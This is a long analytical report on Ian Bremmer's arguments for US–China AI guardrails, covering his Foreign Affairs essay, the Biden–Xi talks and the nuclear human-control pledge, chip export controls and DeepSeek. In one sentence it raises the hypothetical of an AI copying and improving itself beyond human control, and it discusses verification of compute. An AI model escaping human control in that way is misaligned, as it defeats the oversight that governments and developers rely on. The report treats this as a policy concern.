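# Ian Bremmer on US–China AI Competition, Export Controls and Bilateral AI Dialogue

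## Who Ian Bremmer is and why he wants rivals to agree on AI

Ian Bremmer is an American political scientist who works on political risk, or how elections, wars and government decisions affect business. Since 2023 he has argued that the United States and China need some shared limits on artificial intelligence and regular contact about its dangers, even while they compete over it. He has repeated this argument through Joe Biden's talks with Xi Jinping in 2023 and 2024, the market shock that the Chinese company DeepSeek caused in January 2025, and Donald Trump's summits with Xi in 2026.

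Bremmer founded Eurasia Group in 1998. The firm's *Who We Are* calls it the first company devoted exclusively to explaining politics to investors and business decision-makers. In 2017 the firm launched GZERO Media, which carries his television show, newsletter and short video commentaries. Bremmer has also taken part in the diplomacy he comments on. In 2023 he joined the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a 38-member group advising the Secretary-General. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* discloses that he served as a rapporteur. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists him alongside executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and two scholars from Chinese institutions.

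He has commercial interests in the subject. Eurasia Group offers clients advice on AI, supply chains and regulation, according to its *Geotechnology* page. GZERO Media's *Live premiere Nov. 3* (2025) names Microsoft as a partner in its Global Stage event series and lists Eurasia Group, Microsoft and the AI company G42 as co-presenters of a summit in Abu Dhabi.

### Chips, compute and export controls

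Developers train an AI model with a program that works through huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output is good enough. Training a model and later running it for users both need compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the thousand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips working for several months.

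Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips and the machines that make those chips, with China as the main target. These are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, and restricting them can slow the training of new models. But a trained model is a file. If its developer releases it as an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters, then run and modify it without permission, and export controls cannot recall the copies people already have.

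### The argument of "The AI Power Paradox"

Bremmer made his case most fully in *The AI Power Paradox*, which he wrote with Mustafa Suleyman and published in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in August 2023. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running another developer, Inflection AI. The paradox is that AI creates problems for governments and, by changing so fast, makes them progressively harder to solve (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023).

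The first trait Bremmer and Suleyman describe is speed. By their figures, the compute used for the largest models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. The EU's AI Act, the most ambitious law then in preparation, would apply in full only from 2026. The second trait is that AI is easy to copy. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut, and three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. AI is also "dual use", with civilian and military applications that are hard to separate. For example, a system that diagnoses diseases might help someone design one. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that older technologies had some of these traits, but they consider the combination new.

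Outside China, Bremmer and Suleyman write, a handful of companies decide what the models can do and who may use them, and only those companies understand what they are building, or most of it. Bremmer calls this order "technopolar", meaning that technology firms hold powers in their own domains that used to belong to states. Spending figures are consistent with this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The comparison leaves out military budgets, and money is an imperfect measure of control. The article's own example of chip export controls also counts against the claim, since a government told some of the world's most valuable companies which customers they could not have. Bremmer and Suleyman may have underrated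 how much power states keep when they choose to use it.

### Five principles and three bodies

Their remedy, "technoprudentialism," is modeled on macroprudential policy, in which regulators look for dangers to the financial system as a whole, beyond the health of any single bank. Technoprudentialism would aim to find and reduce the risks AI poses to global stability without stifling innovation. They want five principles to guide it.

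- Precautionary: act before harms occur, because some may be irreversible, and make developers show that a system is safe above a reasonable threshold.
- Agile: build institutions that can revise their rules as the technology changes.
- Inclusive: bring companies into summits and have them sign agreements, while states keep the final veto.
- Impermeable: cover every country and the whole supply chain, with easy entry and costly exit, since one "breakout" model could do damage everywhere.
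- Targeted: match the tool to the risk. Disinformation calls for different rules from the sale of chips.

On these principles they would build at least three governance regimes, each with a precedent.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Historical model |
|---|---|---|
| A global scientific panel on AI | Establish shared facts, assess risks and advise governments | The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
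| A US–China arrangement | Manage tension between the main AI powers and slow the spread of dangerous systems | Cold War arms control |
| A Geotechnology Stability Board | Respond to AI crises, and order the removal of extremely dangerous open-weight models | The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and regulators |

The scientific panel now exists. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, also proposed something similar in 2023, but Minkara (2026) describes the panel as the direct product of a recommendation by the advisory body on which Bremmer sat. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and its representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial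 Intelligence Panel* (2026). The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. One of the three proposals has therefore been carried out, but without the universal buy-in that the article called for, because the country with the leading AI companies objected.

The stability board has fared worse. In *What Global AI Governance Must Do* (December 2023), Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues still wanted an international capacity to respond to destabilising AI incidents, as central banks respond to financial crises. The advisory body's final report the next year made seven recommendations, including the scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and a fund for poorer countries, but not a crisis board.

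### What the article asks of Washington and Beijing

Bremmer and Suleyman call the US–China relationship the most important one in AI. "Rightly or wrongly", they write, both governments see AI as a zero-sum contest that will give the winner a decisive edge for decades, so each would see a pause in development as unilateral disarmament. Each fears falling behind the other more than it fears what AI might do to its own society. Each therefore spends heavily on its own systems and tries to keep the other from getting the inputs it needs. In August 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman judged that the United States was doing this far more successfully because of its chip controls.

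Bremmer and Suleyman's proposals for cooperation begin with threats from third parties. Both governments have an interest in slowing the spread of systems that could weaken the authority of states. Both should want safety limits in open-weight models, for example on instructions for making biological or chemical weapons, and they might act together against proliferation. They would have a strong incentive to coordinate if someone built an AI that could copy and improve itself beyond human control. More ambitiously, Bremmer and Suleyman suggest guardrails that a third party would propose and police, with arms-control monitoring of advanced chips and data centres. They do not name the third party.

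In *The AI power paradox*, a video released the next day, Bremmer (2023) called the US–China piece the hardest to put together, because the two countries were not even holding high-level talks on defence. He compared them with the Americans and the Soviets, who hated each other but still discussed which capabilities were too dangerous to develop. He wanted officials and companies to start talking so that they would have a "toolkit" when the first crisis came, though he did not expect an immediate agreement.

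The general case for guardrails, put together from the article and the video, runs as follows.

1. The risks cross borders. Models are easy to copy, so a dangerous one released anywhere can do harm everywhere.
2. Neither state can contain these risks alone. Washington can regulate American companies and restrict chip sales, but it cannot govern what Chinese developers release, and Beijing has the same problem in reverse.
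3. Unmanaged racing raises the risks. A government afraid of falling behind puts speed before caution, and a race without limits could ruin the chances of any wider agreement.
4. Rivals have cooperated before on dangers they shared. The United States and the Soviet Union did so on nuclear weapons, and the United States, China and Europe do so in global finance.
5. So the United States and China should build guardrails now, while they are still competing.

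The first two premises are strongest for the danger that worries Bremmer most. In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* he wrote that he sees the real catastrophic threat as people using powerful, widely available AI for malicious or unintended purposes. A criminal group with a copied model is a problem for both governments, which gives them much more reason to negotiate than lost jobs or domestic surveillance do. Some evidence from legislatures supports the third premise. Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in both countries appeared to back away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind.

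The fourth premise shows only that rivals can cooperate, which doesn't mean that these two will. The financial precedent is the less helpful one, because no government expects to gain a lasting advantage from a banking collapse, while both may expect to gain one from a lead in AI. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a lead in frontier AI turns out to be durable and decisive, the country behind may welcome monitoring, but the country ahead has little reason to accept it. The argument for cooperation requires both governments to doubt that they can win outright, and Bremmer and Suleyman's own description of the two capitals suggests that neither had such doubts in 2023.

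### The trouble with counting software

Where arms control worked, it was partly because inspectors had physical objects to look at. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how, for thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

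Software doesn't pass through a gate that inspectors can watch. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this point most forcefully in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage.) They also argue that China would sign an agreement to slow the United States and then cheat, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They infer China's intentions from those precedents and its record in trade agreements, since there is no AI treaty to judge by.

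Bremmer and Suleyman anticipated the technical half of this problem. Their article calls the nuclear comparison increasingly out of date, because AI is far easier to develop, steal and copy than a warhead and because private companies control it. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman 2023), published in the IMF's magazine that December, conceded that monitoring and verification would be even harder for AI than they had been for nuclear weapons. It proposes monitoring chips and data centres, since these are physical, and argues that controlling key chokepoints helped to contain the Cold War arms race.

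Later research partly supports this answer. A cluster of thousands of chips draws power, needs cooling and is hard to hide. Daley outlines an agreement under which each side would declare any training run above a set amount of compute, laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would check those records against chip inventories. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concluded that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable problems with verification to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed. In 2025, Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways of checking compliance, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. They also warned that states could probably evade the methods that rely on chips and sensors until engineers had substantially improved them.

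Even good hardware monitoring would leave gaps. Better training methods let a developer get more from the same compute, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. An inspector who learns enough to verify a training run may also learn how a rival's best laboratory works, and Daley thinks fear of such spying could make agreement harder as monitoring improves. The largest gap, which Bremmer and Suleyman admit, is that governments can do little to stop a trained model from spreading, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

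Dodge and Hochberg would drop agreements and have the United States deny China chips, cloud access and expertise as broadly as it can. That policy depends on tracking much of the same hardware that inspectors would need to track under an agreement. They cite an alleged fraud in Singapore involving servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services. If chips leak that easily, both denial and inspection become less effective, though stopping a sale is less demanding than verifying what a foreign data centre is doing.

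The objection is also much stronger against caps on AI than against contact between governments. A promise to train nothing above a certain size is worthless if nobody can check it, but a phone line or a regular meeting where each side explains what alarms it can be useful before any inspections begin. Most of what Bremmer asked for in his 2023 video was contact of this kind, and he wanted it in place before a scare forced governments to act. At Davos in January 2026, in GZERO Media's *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?* (2026), he was still warning of an "AI Cuban missile crisis type moment" between the two countries.

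## The Biden–Xi talks and human control of nuclear weapons

Bremmer's argument had its first test three months after *The AI Power Paradox* appeared, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. At their last meeting, in Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

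### Forecasts before Woodside

Some of the press expected much more from the Woodside summit. Four days before it, the *South China Morning Post*, citing unidentified sources, reported that Biden and Xi were ready to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* reported that the word "ban" surprised experts because neither government had signaled that it would accept a binding limit. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) was closer to the outcome, reporting the day before the summit that the two sides would probably create a formal channel for discussing AI.

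Bremmer's forecast fell between these two. In a GZERO video made shortly before the summit, he said he expected "a level of cooperation" between Biden and Xi on regulating military uses of AI. He said the Chinese worried that the Americans were ahead of them in AI and that, without some transparency, military AI could escalate quickly into mutually assured destruction. He contrasted this expected cooperation with China's recent unwillingness to hold high-level military talks on Taiwan or the South China Sea.

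The second reason is stronger. If both armed forces rely on fast automated systems and neither knows how the other's will behave, leaders have less time to find out what has happened after a false alarm. That is dangerous no matter which country is ahead. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the *Foreign Affairs* article, which says neither government would slow down for fear of falling behind. Even if being behind made China want limits, the United States was ahead and had less reason to accept them.

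### What the summit produced

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in one sentence, which says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced systems "through U.S.-China government talks". That sentence doesn't mention weapons or nuclear command. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also announces only talks. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) called this a "modest deliverable" and noted that neither side had explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

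The same American readout announced that high-level military communication would resume, along with talks on defence policy and maritime safety, and phone calls between regional commanders. The contacts Bremmer had described as stuck therefore resumed first, while the readout did not mention military AI. He was right that they had been stuck, since China had suspended defence contacts in August 2022. But the resumption was a smaller change than it looked. Huang and colleagues point out that none of the channels was new, and that Beijing often cuts off military contact to show displeasure and then offers to restore it as a concession.

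Five days after the summit, Bremmer (2023) discussed the results with Helen Walters of TED in *When Biden met Xi*. TwinMind's *When Biden Met Xi*, a machine-generated summary of the conversation, reports that he described the AI outcome as a "Track 1.5" working group, in which officials meet with people from outside government. According to the summary, he thought both governments were trying to catch up on AI and needed the companies' help. He counted the restored military contacts as a gain and named export controls as the major unresolved conflict. He expected more frequent and more constructive contact, but no massive breakthroughs.

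If the summary is accurate, Bremmer was wrong about the format. Both governments had announced official talks, and the Geneva delegation lists include only government and party bodies. He was right about export controls, which became the main source of friction in Geneva.

### Why Geneva stalled

The two governments took six months to go from promising talks to holding a meeting. In April 2024, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* observed that they had made little progress even in defining the working group. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common objectives, the talks could become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances".

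That is a fair description of much of what happened on 14 May. American officials had said beforehand that their policies were not up for negotiation (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). At the meeting they raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (Watson, 2024, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*). The Chinese readout, in Geopolitechs' English version, records a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI. Both sides called the exchange constructive, but they produced no decisions or joint statement (China-US Focus, 2024, *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue*).

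Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations. The United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. He describes the proposed bargain as "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer thinks the United States was right to reject it and should do so again.

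The official delegation lists make the mismatch look less clear-cut. By Watson's account, China's delegation included its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator as well as its diplomats, so it probably had people who could have discussed model testing. But its leader, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The American leaders, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and their team also included the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. The lists give institutions but leave out most of the people, so they don't show how technical either team was. The disagreement over the meeting's purpose is better documented, because it appears in both governments' own accounts.

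This is a problem for Bremmer's case for contact, because a meeting doesn't ensure that both governments want to discuss the same danger. In August 2023 he had wanted officials to talk before a crisis, and in Geneva they did. But China's fear of the American lead, which was his first reason for expecting cooperation, also gave Beijing a reason to spend the meeting on the export controls that helped preserve that lead. Huang and colleagues had advised Washington to exchange safety practices before seeking formal agreements. They had also advised it to watch which Chinese agency took charge, because the agencies differed in expertise and concerns.

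Neither side listed a defence ministry among its participants in Geneva, and neither government's account mentions nuclear weapons. The subject of Bremmer's forecast came up only in Lima.

### The words of the Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The English text of *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words. In China's main readout, reprinted beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, the presidents "stressed" this need, but the difference is unimportant.

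The texts differ more in the language surrounding that phrase. The American readout adds that both leaders saw a need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", and the Chinese ministry's overview includes similar wording. The main Chinese readout omits this, along with the language about addressing AI risks and improving AI safety. Beijing may have been more comfortable with the nuclear sentence than with the broader statements about AI, though a single omission is weak evidence.

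None of the texts defines "control" or "decision", and the nuclear sentence doesn't mention AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences. The press often made the promise sound broader than it was. Semafor's *Xi, Biden call for US-China cooperation on AI, nuclear weapons* (2024) described it as an agreement not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, which could cover much more than the decision to use them.

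The United States, Britain and France had already made a stronger commitment, to maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, as Breaking Defense reported in 2023. The Lima sentence is narrower, as three kinds of AI system illustrate.

The sentence on human control of nuclear weapons rules out an AI system that decides by itself to launch one. It allows automation that carries out a launch after a person has ordered it, because a human has made the decision. Orders given in advance are harder to classify. A leader might instruct a system to fire if it detects that an attack has destroyed the capital. A government could argue that this counts as human control because a person made the choice, perhaps years earlier.

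The Biden–Xi sentence offers almost no protection when an AI filters early-warning data. Suppose software sorts radar and satellite signals and reports that missiles are on their way. The president still decides whether to retaliate, but relies on information the software has assembled. If that information is wrong, human control over the final decision helps only if someone has the time and means to check it. The American, British and French commitment does cover this case, because it includes the word "informing".

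The sentence permits an AI that recommends options to a commander, as long as a person makes the choice. A commander who can question the advice, ask for other options and refuse them all is clearly in control, but one who sees a single recommendation and has four minutes to respond may only be approving the machine's choice. The Lima texts provide no criterion for deciding where control ends.

The statement provides no means of verifying any of this, with no inspections, exchange of information or complaints procedure. Adding them would be hard because the relevant software sits inside some of the most secret systems that either country has. Cold War inspectors could count missiles, but looking at a missile doesn't show whether a program can order its launch. Nover reports in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that a Biden administration memorandum in October 2024 prohibited using AI to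 get around existing launch protocols. Foreign governments can publicly hold Washington to that published rule, but they can't check whether the command system complies with it.

### An easy pledge or a first step

The pledge was arguably easy to make because, as far as the public texts show, neither government had to dismantle or reveal a system. A year before Lima, Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that human control of nuclear weapons was "the lowest-hanging fruit", since even "the craziest dictator" could probably accept it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, acknowledged to reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

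Governments had found it surprisingly hard to commit jointly to human control of nuclear weapons. In 2023 the United States removed the American, British and French commitment from its proposed international declaration on military AI because it feared the passage would deter other countries from signing. When a reporter at Sullivan's briefing noted that China had recently refused to join a declaration in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, Sullivan would not explain what had changed. The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records his reply: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

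Sullivan defended the statement by saying "you need to start somewhere". He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he thought a simple principle would give later officials something to build on. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that this was the first time China had made such a statement. Nover called it "a big victory" for Biden, but he was writing as a contributor to GZERO Media, so his view can't be taken as Bremmer's.

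As a first step, the agreement depended on follow-up for much of its value, but Biden had only two months left in office. Sullivan said Trump's team had given him no assurances that it would carry the agreement forward. Days before the Lima meeting, Lauren Gloudeman, Eurasia Group's China director, told GZERO Media that the channels restored under Biden would most likely freeze as soon as Trump took over. The two governments did not agree on a new AI dialogue until 2026.

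The statement was a small gain. It put China publicly on record, in the same words as the United States, on a point Beijing had avoided. That makes a later reversal more embarrassing and gives negotiators agreed wording that they could extend to other areas, most usefully early warning. But it did not make either country's nuclear forces safer in any way the other could observe.

### How far the forecast held

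Bremmer said that military AI would be an area of cooperation, and a year later it was, narrowly. He deserves some credit, because China's behaviour in Seoul could easily have led an observer to expect the opposite. But "a level of cooperation" is broad enough to cover anything from a single sentence to a treaty. If he meant that the presidents would agree on military AI at Woodside, which is the natural reading of an answer given just before the summit, he was wrong. If he meant regulation, which the question asked about, the Lima statement does not include any.

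Bremmer's conclusion held up better than his reasons. He thought that fear of rapid escalation would make China want transparency, but the Lima statement doesn't require either side to tell the other how it uses AI in its nuclear forces. Sullivan refused to speculate about Chinese motives, and China's accounts don't explain why it changed its position. It may have feared an accident, as Bremmer supposed, or it may equally have wanted a cordial last meeting with Biden and been willing to make a promise that it had no plans to break.

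## Chip export controls and the DeepSeek shock

The export controls that China wanted lifted in Geneva date from 7 October 2022, ten months before *The AI Power Paradox* appeared. Washington has since tightened them, relaxed them under Chinese pressure and tightened them again. Bremmer has commented at several points in this period, including in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that many people took as proof that the controls had failed.

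### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export control rules and grants the licences. Its October 2022 rules blocked designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. They were also meant to stop China from developing supercomputers and making advanced chips of its own. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls the rules the most expansive export control action in decades.

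The purpose of the controls had changed too. Until then, the United States had restricted a technology if its likely use was military or if selling it would endanger an American advantage. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) recounts that Jake Sullivan announced the month before the new rules that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The rules define a controlled chip by its performance, so Nvidia could comply by making a slightly worse one. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* describes how the company reduced the rate at which its A100 and H100 chips exchange data to below the 2022 thresholds. Nvidia could then legally export the slowed H100, called the H800, to China. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by revising the thresholds to cover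 the H800. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, even if the buyer is in Singapore or Malaysia. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H20, specifically to comply (ITIF, 2025).

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a three-tier system for the rest of the world. ITIF said it would have capped chip sales to 120 countries, including India and Singapore. According to Mondaq, the Trump administration chose not to enforce the new requirements for those countries, but the 2023 licence rule stayed in force.

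Trump's policy on sales to China changed more often. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* reports that the administration announced a ban on the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to give the government 15% of their China sales in exchange for licences. Jennifer Lind, a Dartmouth political scientist, told the magazine that decisions about what to ban were now based on "political whim", with little calculation of the effect on Chinese military power.

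In December Trump offered China the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). He kept Nvidia's top products off limits, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) described the H200 as at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set the conditions in a rule issued in January. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, that production for China won't take factory capacity from them, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent tester in the United States must also check the chip's performance.

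Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that sales of the licensed chips were still stalled in September 2026. According to a Fudan University analysis, Trump had blamed Beijing in May, saying that China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips.

Chinese buyers were getting restricted chips in other ways. Natalie Johnson's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026) counts roughly six American prosecutions for smuggling, including one concerning a Texas ring that allegedly removed Nvidia labels from $160 million worth of shipments. Chinese companies could also rent time on chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them, a gap that TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

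On 16 November 2026, the Bureau introduced a rule requiring licences for chips going to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute remotely to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Derek Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

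As of early December 2026, a Chinese company can buy an H200 or a weaker chip if Washington grants a licence and Beijing allows the purchase. It can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, even through a foreign subsidiary.

### Bremmer for and against the controls

Bremmer has described the effects of the controls more than he has endorsed or opposed them. In a November 2022 television interview with the journalist David Sanger, transcribed on SemiWiki's forum as *David Sanger, Ian Bremmer, Gzero World episode 11/10/22*, he called them "comprehensive and strategic" and said they were meant to contain China's development of a core part of its advanced technology. He then asked Sanger how they would affect the security balance, but didn't give his own view.

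Bremmer came closest to defending the controls when Trump gave some of them up. In a July 2025 column for GZERO Media, he wrote that the H20 reversal "amounts to unilateral disarmament", because advanced chips are the biggest constraint on China's ability to compete with the United States in AI. He and Suleyman had used the same phrase in 2023 to describe how each government would regard a pause in AI development. In a video for GZERO Media, he described easing technology restrictions to obtain minerals as "giving away the store".

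The July column could also support a case against the controls, although Bremmer doesn't make it. He writes that Beijing copied the American licensing system for chips to create its own for critical minerals, then used it to make Trump retreat. On this account, the controls gave China a model for restrictions that worked better than the American ones. Bremmer instead blames Trump for overestimating his leverage, and decades of Western underinvestment in mining and processing.

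His latest comment is similarly mixed. In *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Bremmer (2026) called the existing controls "previously weak" and said the administration had calibrated the November rule to calm public anger over Nvidia's sales without overly antagonising Xi just before a meeting. He expected both Trump and the next president to find that balance hard to sustain. Together, these statements suggest he believes the controls give Washington real leverage, which it should not give up for little in return. In them, he doesn't say how strict the controls should be, or whether he would accept looser ones in exchange for guardrails.

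### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. *AI's Emerging Paradox* (Rinehart, 2025) notes that the company released its R1 model hours before Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through intermediate steps before it answers.

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains the method. DeepSeek started with the base version of V3, a general model it had released the month before, and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in the required format and let the model find its own way of reaching them. During this training, an early version's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Further training made the output easier to read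 and produced R1. *LLMs4All* (2025) puts R1's reasoning on a par with that of OpenAI's o1. Unlike o1, R1 was open-weight.

The famous figure of about $6 million comes from the earlier model's paper, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million hours of chip time. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The report warns that this total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Since it is a notional rent, it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the cluster. It doesn't cover the training that turned V3 into R1, the model that caused the shock.

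The final training run was still very cheap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with that of Meta's Llama 3.1, which performs similarly or worse but took 30.84 million GPU hours, eleven times as many, on the superior H100. Part of the saving came from a design that uses only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision. According to GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?*, critics alleged that the company had been dishonest about its costs. Some suspected that it had chips it couldn't admit to owning.

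Investors reacted before anyone could settle the matter. Bruegel's *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence after DeepSeek* (2025) describes a "massive correction" in American technology companies' valuations. Those valuations depended partly on the belief that better AI would need ever more expensive hardware, which R1 made look less certain.

### The forecast of 30 January 2025

Ten days after the release, Bremmer (2025) said in *DeepSeek puts US-China relations on edge* that people were worried because China seemed much closer to the United States than they had thought. He predicted much tougher competition and a far greater American effort to contain China across advanced technology. He therefore didn't expect the trade deal that some observers thought Trump wanted. He judged China "way ahead in data" and the United States ahead in compute, and he thought Washington would also use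 its influence with other countries.

For about three months events went his way. The administration banned the H20 in April and imposed what Bremmer later described as effectively a trade embargo. Then China restricted exports of critical minerals. Teer (2025) argues in *Tech War 2.0* that this forced Washington to bargain over security controls it had treated as non-negotiable. The H20 returned to the market in July. In October Trump and Xi reached a truce, which the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025) called fragile and "not a reset". The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule extending controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists.

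The forecast of no deal was therefore wrong within nine months, though the deal was limited. The forecast of tougher containment matched what many in Washington wanted, but they could not sustain it in 2025. That forecast looks better again after November 2026. Bremmer had missed China's leverage. In January he talked about American "firepower" and mentioned nothing that Beijing could withhold, but in his July column he names minerals as the main reason for Trump's retreat.

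Bremmer's claim about compute has held up. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire argues that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can't catch up with Nvidia. The claim about data is harder to check, because Bremmer didn't say what kind he meant. China may well have more records of how people shop, pay and travel, but DeepSeek credits its results to model design and training methods in its papers. The technique behind R1 also needed fewer examples written by people. Even if China had a large lead in data, that doesn't explain the event Bremmer was asked about.

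### Did the controls fail?

Rush Doshi, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek*, divided commentators into "hypers", who thought DeepSeek had found a way to cope with scarce chips, and "downplayers", who suspected it had a hidden supply of them. The policy dispute overlaps with this one but doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek had secret chips.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, since engineers with limited hardware were learning to use it more efficiently. Bremmer's colleague Xiaomeng Lu, Eurasia Group's geotechnology director, told GZERO Media that DeepSeek "shines a spotlight on the limits" of the controls. Kumar (2025) argued in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that the restrictions also pushed China to build its own AI hardware, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* said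 they "turbocharged" its drive for self-reliance. An early sign of this came in 2023, when the search company Baidu ordered chips from Huawei, as GZERO Media reported.

The day after the Brookings piece, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called it shortsighted to claim that controls were futile. DeepSeek's hardware supports that reply. The company said it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2022 thresholds and could sell legally in China for about a year. Chips bought before a ban keep working after it, so R1 was a poor test of the 2023 rules. DeepSeek's chief executive had said, in a remark quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, that money was not his problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Reasoning models also use more compute every time they answer, so a laboratory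 that can train one cheaply may still struggle to serve millions of users.

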